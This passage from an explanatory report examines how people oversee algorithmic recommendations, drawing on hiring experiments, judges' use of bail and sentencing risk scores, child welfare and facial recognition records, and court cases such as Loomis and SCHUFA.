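Before the deciders saw any applicants, the researchers asked which characteristics mattered to them and whom they would favour. About half (51%) preferred men, 60% preferred Germans, and only 17% called gender irrelevant. The more strongly someone had favoured women or Italians, the more often they later chose such applicants, whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. A fair recommendation therefore did not stop people from acting on their own preferences.

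Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether fair and accurate advice might help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely, a concern the economist T. A. Khan raised in 2023. In the 2025 report's example, a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, but the employer hires a woman only if she is at least two points better. With an AI that measures quality perfectly, the employer sees that she is only one point better and hires the man. Without the AI, the employer has to guess, and he hires the woman if he overestimates the gap, for example by rating her at 8 and the man at 5.

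The experiment found no sign that AI sharpened people's discrimination. Their preferences influenced their choices about as strongly with AI as without it. But the test was weak, because the AI could have this effect only if people used its information, and they mostly didn't.

The same result raises doubts about part of the researchers' conclusion. They write that deciders overrode the fair AI to favour the candidates they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. If the second claim were true, preferences should have mattered more with the generic AI, because people who favoured men would have followed it while people who favoured women resisted it. In most of the comparisons, they did not. Some evidence does support the claim, because the generic AI moved male deciders towards men more than it moved female deciders. The safest reading is that people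 acted on their preferences about as much as they would have anyway, and that the AI's grades had a small additional effect.

### "A bank is there to make money"

The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with seven of them. When asked about a discriminatory recommendation, one participant from a German bank asked whether to take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people" (quoted by Gaudeul and colleagues). Others said they would follow their company's policy if it favoured certain applicants. Participants generally saw their role as representing their employer, and they put the employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

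The interviewees were volunteers, and 13 interviews are too few to show how common the attitude is, but their answers help explain why disclosing the bias achieved so little. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the disclosure gave deciders epistemic access but not fitting intentions. A loan officer may understand that a score disadvantages women and still assume that the bank has its reasons. Most interviewees did not know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination, especially by AI systems.

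They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Several believed they could judge an applicant's particular situation better than an AI, especially in an interview. One banking employee said they could depart from a system's risk rating after speaking to the customer if they had a good justification. This is close to what supporters of human oversight hope for, but it is also where an employee's own prejudices can most easily affect the decision, because it is hard to check an impression from a conversation.

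### Selective adherence

Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes, such as a stereotype. In experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave people a prediction that a teacher would perform badly, together with other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants did not trust the algorithm more than the expert, so the experiment found no automation bias. But in a second study, participants were more inclined to follow a negative prediction when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The source again made no significant difference.

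Both of those studies used members of the public. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, they found no selective adherence. They suggest that officials were more alert to discrimination because of a recent national scandal, in which the Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results to handle childcare benefits. If they are right, awareness can help, although it took a scandal to produce it. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because it had no comparable group of officials from before the scandal.

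Other experiments have also produced mixed results. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in which police officers followed AI advice when it matched their professional intuition. They also cite Jussupow and colleagues (2021), who found that only evaluators aware of gender stereotypes in society relied less on a gender-biased AI. Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh (2024) found that people do not necessarily feel guilty when they follow a biased algorithm, which may explain why others do not resist. They explain this lack of guilt as a form of obedience to authority.

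Race has a similar effect on how people use risk scores. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict how risky it would be to release criminal defendants before trial. Seeing an algorithm's scores led participants to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones. Even if an algorithm passes a fairness test before it is put into use, people can introduce a disparity by giving the same advice more weight for one group than for another. The participants were not judges, and their predictions did not affect whether anyone was released.

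### Equal candidates and biased recommendations

The strongest evidence that people accept discriminatory advice comes from *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a University of Washington study by Aylin Caliskan and colleagues. Participants chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the five were qualified and had equal credentials, and details such as a name or membership of the Asian Student Union indicated their race. Each participant completed four trials, the first without AI and the others with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations (HCAMag, *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*). The researchers simulated the recommendations to control the amount of bias, which they based on their 2024 study of three common AI systems.

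Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. Unlike the decision-makers in Italy and Germany, these participants began with no measurable racial preference and adopted the AI's.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap between 90% and 55%. The Washington candidates were equally qualified, so participants had no reason in the files to reject the recommendation. In the European experiment, applicants also differed in education, income and interview score, and participants had just written down their own preferences. The Washington result is therefore most relevant to close decisions, such as choosing among several good candidates for one interview. In such cases an overseer can defend every individual choice, and the discrimination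 is visible only in the totals, as with the loan refusals discussed earlier.

HCAMag reports that bias dropped by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, a timed exercise that measures how readily people connect a group with a quality such as high status. This reduction is small compared with the effect of the biased recommendations. It also comes from a single session, so it doesn't show that a test taken during training would still influence a loan officer months later.

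There is some evidence that AI can reduce discrimination in hiring. Gaudeul and colleagues summarise two field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs, in which Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2023) found that AI helped close the gender gap. It corrected evaluators' beliefs about applicants, and women were more motivated to apply because they expected AI to be fairer. These experiments tested the benefits of using AI in recruitment, so they don't show that a human reviewer would have caught discrimination by a biased AI.

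### Which failure the legal duty addresses

The AI Act mainly addresses the first failure, in which the overseer accepts a discriminatory output. Automation bias is the only bias named in Article 14. Corrêa and colleagues similarly describe human oversight as a way to address AI bias and so protect the right to non-discrimination. In both the provision and this justification for it, the person's role is to correct a problem that comes from the system.

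Article 14 offers much less protection against a discriminatory override. It sets no conditions on an overseer's reasons for disregarding or reversing an output. Its general aim is to minimise risks to fundamental rights that arise from using the system. A lawyer could argue that this covers a prejudiced overseer too, but an officer who rejects a fair recommendation because the applicant is a woman might have refused her without any system. Warning the officer about automation bias could make discrimination more likely if it encouraged the officer to trust their own judgement more.

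This gap becomes more important as systems improve. Article 10 of the Act requires providers to examine their data for biases and take measures against them. If they succeed, a larger share of the remaining discrimination will come from the people who review the outputs. The bank's duty under Article 26 to monitor the system would not necessarily reveal this discrimination, because reviewers could make discriminatory decisions even when the scores are fair.

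Equality law covers the second failure, since an employer may not discriminate against a job applicant, whether the idea came from software or from a manager. But the applicant still has to find out about the discrimination, and her right to an explanation under Article 86 may not help. If the system recommended hiring her and the manager refused, the employer might argue that the right does not apply because the decision was not based on the system's output. She would then never learn that the system had recommended her, which could have been her best evidence.

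### How well the experiments represent real decisions

The Joint Research Centre's applicants were real people who gained or lost money through the deciders' choices, an advantage over hypothetical cases. But the tasks were highly simplified. Adding numbers for five minutes is not much like a job, and the trust game measured people's willingness to return money but not their ability to do so. In the workshops, professionals questioned the use of income in hiring and education in lending, and they wanted information they would normally have. The researchers also left out the clearest cases by never pairing applicants whose overall grades differed by more than two steps. These limitations may have made the advice seem less useful than it would at work.

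The stakes were also small. An HR decider who always followed the generic AI would have earned about 84 cents more on average, and a banking decider about 43 cents. An applicant who did not get the job lost a wage of €4.30. The answers were anonymous, so no decider had to fear a discrimination claim or explain a choice to a manager. Higher stakes might lead people to think harder about fairness, or equally to follow the most profitable advice, as the interviewees' loyalty to their employers suggests. Real hiring records could help show which happens, but Caliskan told HCAMag that access to them is "almost impossible" because of privacy concerns.

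Telling overseers about the bias made their task easier than it would usually be. A provider that knew its system marked women down would be expected to fix it, so a real loan officer is more likely to face an undisclosed bias. She would have to discover it from individual files, which is close to impossible for the statistical reasons given earlier. The experiment can't show how much the disclosure helped, because everyone who had an AI was told about its bias. But if people didn't reliably resist a bias they knew about, there is little reason to expect them to do so when it is undisclosed.

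The "fair" models may also be less fair than the label suggests. The researchers removed gender and nationality from the models after failing to get satisfactory results for both at once with a standard software correction toolkit. A model without these characteristics can still disadvantage women through other data. For example, the fair lending model gave the greatest weight to high income, so it would tend to favour men wherever men earn more. Under EU law, using an apparently neutral criterion is indirect discrimination if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Experts whom Gaudeul and colleagues invited to a workshop also questioned whether leaving out sensitive attributes guarantees fairness.

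Both fair models also gave better grades to applicants aged 18 to 34, although EU employment law restricts age discrimination too. A decider who overrode the fair hiring model in favour of a 60-year-old might therefore have been correcting discrimination, so it is risky to treat every departure from the fair AI as a failure of oversight. An organisation that audited its overseers by counting how often they departed from a "fair" system would face the same problem.

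## Records of how officials, judges and police use algorithmic advice

The participants in most of these experiments had little to lose. In a court or a child welfare agency, a wrong decision can keep someone in jail or separate a child from their parents, and the official who made it may have to defend it in public. Researchers study such decisions through administrative records, which show what the algorithm advised and what the official then did. The most detailed studies come from the United States and concern fairly simple statistical scores.

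### Judges who depart from risk scores

When American judges set bail, they decide the terms on which a defendant may leave jail before trial, which often include a payment. Kentucky's judges had a checklist that sorted defendants into low, moderate and high risk of missing court or being rearrested. In June 2011, a new law required judges to consider the risk level. It recommended release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, who made up about 90% of cases, but judges could still decide otherwise.

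Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief for the American Constitution Society, calculated that full compliance with the recommendations would have raised the pretrial release rate of these defendants by 37 percentage points. The rate rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, then fell below its original level within a couple of years. The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of these defendants, departing from the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Across judges, the share granted such release ranged from almost none to more than 70%.

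The recommendation changed what judges ordered. The Intercept (2020) reports that releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. Many of these defendants would probably have paid bail and been released anyway, which would explain why a large change in bail terms did so little to reduce the jail population.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used about 131,000 Kentucky bail decisions to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. In June 2011 the state began attaching advice to a risk level that judges could already request, without changing how it calculated the level. Albright compared defendants just below and just above the high-risk threshold, before and after the change, and estimated that the advice alone made release without money bail 30 to 40% more common for those just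 below it. Such releases rose by about 15 percentage points even among people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, although judges can hardly have learned anything new from the label "low risk".

Albright's explanation is that judges who followed the recommendation could share the blame with whoever designed it if a defendant committed a crime after release. Albright also cites a study by Hausman (2024) of US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their algorithm. The algorithm's predictions changed at the same time, so the study can't isolate the effect of removing the recommendations.

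Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2002 to identify the 25% of non-violent offenders with the lowest risk, so that judges could divert them from prison or jail, for example to probation. The median judge diverted about 40% of those the tool recommended, and individual judges' rates ranged from around 20% to almost 70%. Across all eligible offenders, the diversion rate fell from 34% to 33%.

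Although the average stayed flat, the score affected individuals. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff, who should otherwise be much alike. Those who barely qualified for diversion were six percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges had shifted punishment from people with low scores to people with high ones, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell as a result.

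### Who gains when judges use their discretion

In both states the tool mostly recommended leniency, so a judge who overrode it usually made the defendant worse off. Many defendants would have done better without human oversight, even though it is meant to protect people from the machine.

Judges' treatment of young defendants in Virginia is an exception. Age is one of the strongest predictors of crime, so the tool gave young defendants high scores. Judges continued to treat youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less culpable. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the tool raised young defendants' probability of incarceration by four percentage points relative to older ones, and that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had fully complied. Supporters of oversight hope for this kind of result, because the judges gave weight to a legitimate reason for leniency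 that raised the defendant's score on a tool built only to predict reoffending.

Judges' discretion had a different effect on racial disparities. Across Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed these disparities, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. In the courts that responded most to the scores, the disparities grew. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient towards a white defendant with a high score than towards a Black defendant with the same score.

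An earlier paper by Albright (2019) found a similar pattern in Kentucky. As De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) summarise it in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the racial gap widened after the reform because judges in whiter counties followed the lenient recommendations more often, and because judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often when the defendant was Black. Similarly, the online workers in Green and Chen's experiment let the same scores weigh more heavily against Black defendants.

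### Whether overrides are better than the algorithm

A judge who overrides an algorithm's score may have information the algorithm lacks. Testing this requires comparing the results of the judge's decisions with the results the algorithm's advice would have produced. But nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have missed court or committed a crime if released.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses this problem using bail decisions from a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. About 60 judges worked in rotating shifts, so defendants were assigned to them almost at random. Some judges released far more people than others. The researchers used the change in defendants' misconduct from strict judges to lenient ones to estimate what misconduct would have been if everyone below a given score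 had gone free. They then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores, so that a judge wouldn't look better or worse merely for being strict.

Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, and nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. They were similar to the others in demographics, politics and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

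The good judges seem to have differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting money bail, while the others gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. These other judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a different person had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

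A bad override can keep a defendant in jail while someone more dangerous is released. The study's measure of misconduct includes new arrests, which depend partly on police decisions about where and whom to arrest. The study is a strong test of whether judges predict misconduct better than the score does, but a weaker test of whether they treat defendants fairly.

### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

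A software fault in Allegheny County introduced errors into decisions about child abuse, which researchers could not ethically have done on purpose. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to investigate the family. Since August 2016, the worker has usually seen a score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records. If the score for the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or higher, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

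The county later discovered that the tool had been calculating some scores from wrong inputs, such as a zero where the records showed previous contact with the authorities. Most scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. They used 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch, excluding those in which the worker had no choice.

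Workers investigated 66% of all the families that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They were more sceptical of the mistaken labels but still followed most of them.

Workers did much better when the score was too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. When a case should have carried the mandatory label, workers were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw. The investigations seem to have been justified, because among the families it investigated in the 11 to 15 range, the county offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

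The share of high-risk cases that workers investigated rose from 58% to 71% when the tool arrived, so they were using it and did not avoid its errors simply by ignoring it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers resisted the errors because they could still hear the call and search the original records, and because they had learned to do the job before the tool existed. It is uncertain whether people hired later would do as well.

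The workers were good at finding children whom the tool had missed but less good at sparing families an unnecessary investigation. Outside the highest range of scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no comparably clear sign that workers noticed when a score was too high. The difference may reflect the workers' priorities, since overlooking an abused child is worse than making a needless visit, but a family that has done nothing wrong also has a right to be left alone.

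*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes a study in which Allegheny's call workers had received minimal information about how the tool worked, thought it unreliable, and played a guessing game together to learn more about it. They lacked the understanding of a system's capacities and limitations that Article 14 of the AI Act emphasises. They still caught many of the tool's errors, apparently because their knowledge of families was more useful than knowledge of the model.

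Staff elsewhere may depend more on algorithmic advice. Caseworkers at one child welfare agency relied heavily on algorithms for high-stakes decisions, according to two years of research summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

### Race in child welfare decisions

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* also cites a study which found that decisions based on the Allegheny tool alone would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding the tool. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022), the same researchers repeated the study using a different way of selecting referrals, which county staff had recommended. This partly meant excluding families with an open case. Workers investigate these families automatically, so an override rate that includes them counts cases in which nobody made a decision.

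Other studies credit the algorithm. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) found that access to a risk score reduced unwarranted investigations of low-risk Black children. The estimates are imprecise, but taken at face value they suggest the tool may have removed the racial disparity entirely. Grimon and Mills think a low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

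*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a second randomised evaluation, with 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The evaluation found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

These findings are compatible, because a worker with a score can be fairer than either the score alone or a worker without one. But neither trial had a group in which the algorithm acted alone, so the trials measure the benefit of adding the tool, not the benefit of overseeing it.

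### Police officers and face matches

A facial recognition match is easier to check than a risk score, because an officer can stop the person and ask for identification. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, of the University of Essex, observed six deployments during the London police's trials of live facial recognition and published an independent report in 2019. Cameras scanned passers-by and software compared their faces with a watchlist. Officers judged each match before anyone approached the person.

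Officers judged 26 of the software's 42 assessable matches to be credible. Four of the people matched disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the other 22, and only eight were the person on the watchlist, so the officers had accepted at least 14 false matches.

The officers' review filtered out some errors. They rejected 16 matches, probably all wrong, and stopping those people too would have led to many more mistaken stops. But at least 14 people who were not on the list still had to explain themselves to the police after an officer had checked the match. A second officer, as Article 14 requires for some uses, would help only if that officer examined the images afresh instead of assuming that a colleague had already done so.

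The evidence on risk scores in policing is thinner. The EDPS's TechDispatch issue *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) discusses the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to classify suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on whether to charge a suspect or offer a rehabilitation programme, and they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias. Frequent agreement alone does not show automation bias, because officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right.

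### What an override rate can prove

According to published figures, staff using European public systems rarely override the software. In Poland, employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Staff changed the profile in fewer than one in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again. An outside audit by the Eticas Foundation found in 2022 that police kept the automatic score about 95% of the time. Staff in Catalan prisons use the RisCanvi system to predict whether prisoners will reoffend, and they disagreed with it in about 3% of cases, according to the research group AlgorithmWatch.

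| System | What it recommended | How often people departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail | Release without money bail | About 63% (median judge) |
| Virginia sentencing | Diversion from prison or jail | About 60% (median judge) |
| Mid-Atlantic city, bail | Detention | Over 50% |
| Mid-Atlantic city, bail | Release | About 12% |
| London facial recognition | Treat the passer-by as a match | 38% (16 of 42) |
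| Allegheny hotline | Mandatory investigation | 34% |
| VioGén | A risk level for the woman | About 5% |
| RisCanvi | A risk level for the prisoner | About 3% |
| Polish employment offices | A profile for the unemployed person | Under 1% |

The override rates don't show that American judges think for themselves and Polish clerks do not. If a system makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions and an excellent overseer corrects them all, she overrides 2% of its outputs. If another system makes 2,000 errors in 10,000 decisions and a careless overseer notices only 200, he also overrides 2%, but leaves 1,800 people with a wrong decision.

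A high override rate is just as ambiguous. In the mid-Atlantic city, the judges who beat the algorithm and those who did worse overrode it about equally often, at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Angelova and colleagues also cite a study of hiring by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in which managers who overrode recommendations more often made worse hires. A regulator who demanded more overrides could therefore get worse decisions.

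Judges in that city overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, but this overall rate combines decisions to jail defendants with decisions to free them. The judges rejected 12% of release recommendations and half of detention recommendations. Because the algorithm recommended release for about 84% of defendants, the two kinds of override affected roughly the same number of people.

An agency can't tell an accurate system from an inattentive overseer unless it knows how often the outputs are wrong. It could have experts reassess, without seeing the outputs, a random sample of cases that includes some where the overseer accepted the output. That would show what share of wrong outputs and what share of right outputs the overseer overrides, the two rates used earlier to calculate whether oversight reduces harm. Time stamps are weaker evidence because a person can spend ten minutes on a file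 and learn nothing.

Later outcomes are a poor substitute for reassessment, because the decision often determines which outcomes anyone can see. If Angelova and colleagues had not used the random assignment of judges by the court's rota, their data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. A bank has the same problem with the applicants it refuses. It could assign similar applications to its loan officers at random and compare their results.

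### Time, blame and the need to justify an override

In Kentucky, a court officer describes a bail case to the judge by telephone, and the judge decides within minutes. In the mid-Atlantic city, bail hearings generally last less than five minutes, and the judge has usually decided beforehand from a written report. The defendant appears by video link from jail, the judge typically asks no questions, and the public defender says little. A human makes every one of these decisions, but the defendant has almost no chance to correct a mistake in the report or explain what it leaves out.

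Fear of blame pushes judges toward detention. Stevenson and Doleac interviewed judges in Virginia, many of whom said that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for the judge than detaining someone who would not have. Voters hear about the first mistake but seldom about the second. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants changed little, so public scrutiny made the judges follow the algorithm more often without making their decisions more accurate.

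The only change that Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders allowed was longer sentences for those with high scores. Yet sentences for sex offenders fell overall, because judges became more lenient towards those with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac hypothesise that a low score protected judges politically. Together with Albright's results, this suggests that whether officials follow advice depends partly on whom it protects.

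The EDPS likewise warns that overseers may not dare to override a system in case it later turns out to have been right. Agreeing is also less work where an override needs approval or a written justification. The field studies do not show how much this extra work matters. Kentucky's judges could override the recommendation with a couple of words, such as "flight risk", and did so most of the time. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to override, and still closed a third of the cases labelled mandatory. The difference in override rates cannot be attributed to the approval requirement, because the two groups differ in too many other ways. An agency could measure the effect by requiring a written justification for overrides only in randomly chosen cases.

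### Where the records disagree with the experiments

Most of the laboratory studies of doctors found that they accepted too many wrong outputs. By contrast, the bail and sentencing records show judges rejecting advice so often that a reform changed little. Most of the mid-Atlantic judges still fit Green's claim that people cannot reliably correct algorithms, because they readily overrode the algorithm but did so badly.

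De-Arteaga and colleagues offer a possible reason for the difference. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as reading a scan, where a correct answer already exists, and algorithm aversion in predictions of people's behaviour, where even the best forecaster is often wrong. The London officers, who believed the software too often, had a diagnostic task, while the judges had to predict behaviour. Lending and hiring also involve prediction, so a loan officer might be more inclined to trust her own judgement than the experiments with doctors suggest.

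Her position also differs from a judge's because judges have a strong tradition of independence and no manager who sets targets. The Polish clerks, who worked for the office that used the software, are a closer comparison, and they almost never changed its output. But nobody has measured how many of the profiles they accepted were wrong.

The best evidence that staff catch errors comes from Allegheny County, which may be an unusually favourable case. The county disclosed its software fault and shared its data, which De-Arteaga and colleagues say is uncommon. An agency with careless staff and a faulty system has little reason to let researchers study it. Private lenders and employers, who will owe the AI Act's oversight duties from December 2027, currently have no obligation to publish comparable records.

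## What court rulings and inquiries show about failed oversight

Courts and official inquiries can fill part of this gap because they can make an organisation hand over documents and explain how its staff checked a system. Their findings show in detail how oversight failed particular people and who took the blame. They cannot show how often oversight fails, because nobody sues when a loan officer notices a wrong score and approves the loan. If one in 50 missed errors led to a court case, ten cases would suggest about 500 missed errors, but readers of those cases could not tell whether overseers had caught another 500 errors or 50,000.

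### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance towards childcare costs. In 2013 it began using a model that learned from past applications and gave new ones a risk score. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand.

Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these reviewers received no information about why an application had been given a high risk score. The score gave them a reason to look for faults, but they could not judge whether the suspicion made sense. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

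Explaining the scores to reviewers would not have been enough to protect the parents. Under the tax administration's reading of the law, a parent who could not document a small part of the costs had to repay the whole year's allowance, which could mean a debt of tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. A careful reviewer who applied the rules as the court understood them could therefore still leave a family with such a debt over a missing receipt. Fraud teams also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who had used the same childcare agency, regardless of their scores. The affair is better evidence of what happens when parents selected by a biased process face a harsh policy than of how well reviewers check scores.

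At least one employee did object. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the benefits department, warned in a memo that the department had acted wrongly in one of the group investigations and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not act on it. She understood the problem and wanted to fix it, but she lacked what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

A Dutch parliamentary inquiry published its findings, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. It faulted ministers, parliament, the tax administration and the administrative courts, and the government resigned the next month. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation. Blame thus moved up the hierarchy, rather than falling on the workers closest to the system, as it does in a "moral crumple zone". This may be partly because parliament investigated, since an employer investigating its own failure has more to gain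 from blaming a clerk.

The state promised each recognised victim at least €30,000. Many parents waited years for a decision on their claims, and some lost homes or jobs in the meantime.

### The wrongful arrest in Detroit

In October 2018 someone stole watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a still from the security video through facial recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams. The document sent to the Detroit police had a warning in capital letters that the match was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest. The investigators were supposed to find out whether any other evidence pointed to Williams.

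Detroit police put Robert Williams's photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the surveillance video that the facial recognition match came from. She picked Williams, and a magistrate signed the warrant. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. He learned that the software had been used when a detective remarked during questioning that the computer must have got it wrong.

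An analyst, a detective, a contractor and a magistrate had all dealt with the match before the arrest. But the software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor who viewed the line-up only judged the same resemblance. Her answer added almost no new information, although on paper it looked like an eyewitness identification. Article 14's two-person check has the same weakness if both people compare the same two images.

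Detroit's police chief, James Craig, called the investigation "sloppy", and the software's suppliers also blamed how investigators had used the result. This criticism was partly fair, because the investigators ignored an explicit warning. But Craig had also told a public meeting in 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if the police used it alone. If that estimate was roughly right, his department had adopted a tool that would usually give investigators the wrong name, and relied on them to notice. Green's objection that such blame protects the people who chose the system fits this case well.

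Criticising the investigators did not prevent a similar case. In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. They had again followed a facial recognition match with a photo line-up.

Prosecutors dropped the case against Williams, and he sued. In June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to change its rules. Its police must now have independent evidence before they arrest someone identified by a match, or by a line-up that follows directly from a match. The city also agreed to audit earlier cases in which officers had used the technology to obtain a warrant. This settlement may protect people better than a general demand for meaningful review, because an outsider can check whether a file contains independent evidence much more easily than whether an officer thought hard about a match.

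### *State v. Loomis*

A Wisconsin judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, before he sentenced Eric Loomis, and nobody in the state claimed that the judge had been careless. Prosecutors had linked Loomis to a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing from police and to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him as high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

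Loomis argued that the court's use of COMPAS scores at his sentencing violated his right to due process. He said he could not challenge the accuracy of the scores because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret. He also objected that the scores described groups of offenders, although he was entitled to an individual sentence, and that the tool took account of his gender.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in 2016. It noted that Loomis could check his own answers to the questionnaire and the public records behind the score. The court held that judges could consider the scores as long as they gave other reasons for the sentence and did not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required future reports to warn judges about the tool's limits, including that the company had not disclosed how the tool weighed each factor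 and that studies had raised concerns about how it classified minority offenders.

The judge's discretion therefore made the scores acceptable. Green rejects this reasoning because a score that changes nothing is useless. The court's distinction between considering a score and letting it determine the outcome is also very hard to apply. The trial judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. He may have been right, but nobody could test his statement, and in the Virginia study of offenders on either side of a cutoff, scores did change sentences.

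The warning is a weak remedy too. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, a warning led people to check more but not to make better choices. Judges may respond differently, but the Wisconsin court cited no evidence that they would. One of its members, Shirley Abrahamson, wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. Sentencing judges have less time and no teams of lawyers to explain the tool, so they are unlikely to understand it better.

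The Wisconsin Supreme Court found no failure of oversight, so it held nobody responsible, and Loomis's sentence stood. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### SCHUFA and the lender that follows the score

The EU's Court of Justice took a more sceptical view of human discretion in the SCHUFA case, C-634/21. A lender had refused a loan to a person identified in court papers as OQ after receiving a poor credit score from the agency SCHUFA. When OQ asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

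If the Court had accepted this argument, neither company would have owed OQ much. The lender could have said that an employee made the decision, and it could not have explained the score because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated it. SCHUFA did know, but it would not have counted as having made a decision. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

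In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. This applies even if a loan officer signs off at the end. Corrêa and colleagues cite the case as one in which the Court linked meaningful human intervention to fairness. The link is indirect, because the judges did not examine how any employee had reviewed OQ's application. They mainly wanted to ensure that applicants do not lose protection when a decision is split between two companies.

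The Court set no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. A lender might argue that its officers do not draw strongly on scores because they approve 10% of applicants with low ones. The test concerns how much the score influences the outcome, not how well the officer does her job. This favours the applicant, who does not have to prove that anyone was inattentive.

The ruling did not get OQ a loan. The case went back to the German court, which still had to decide whether national law validly permitted the scoring.

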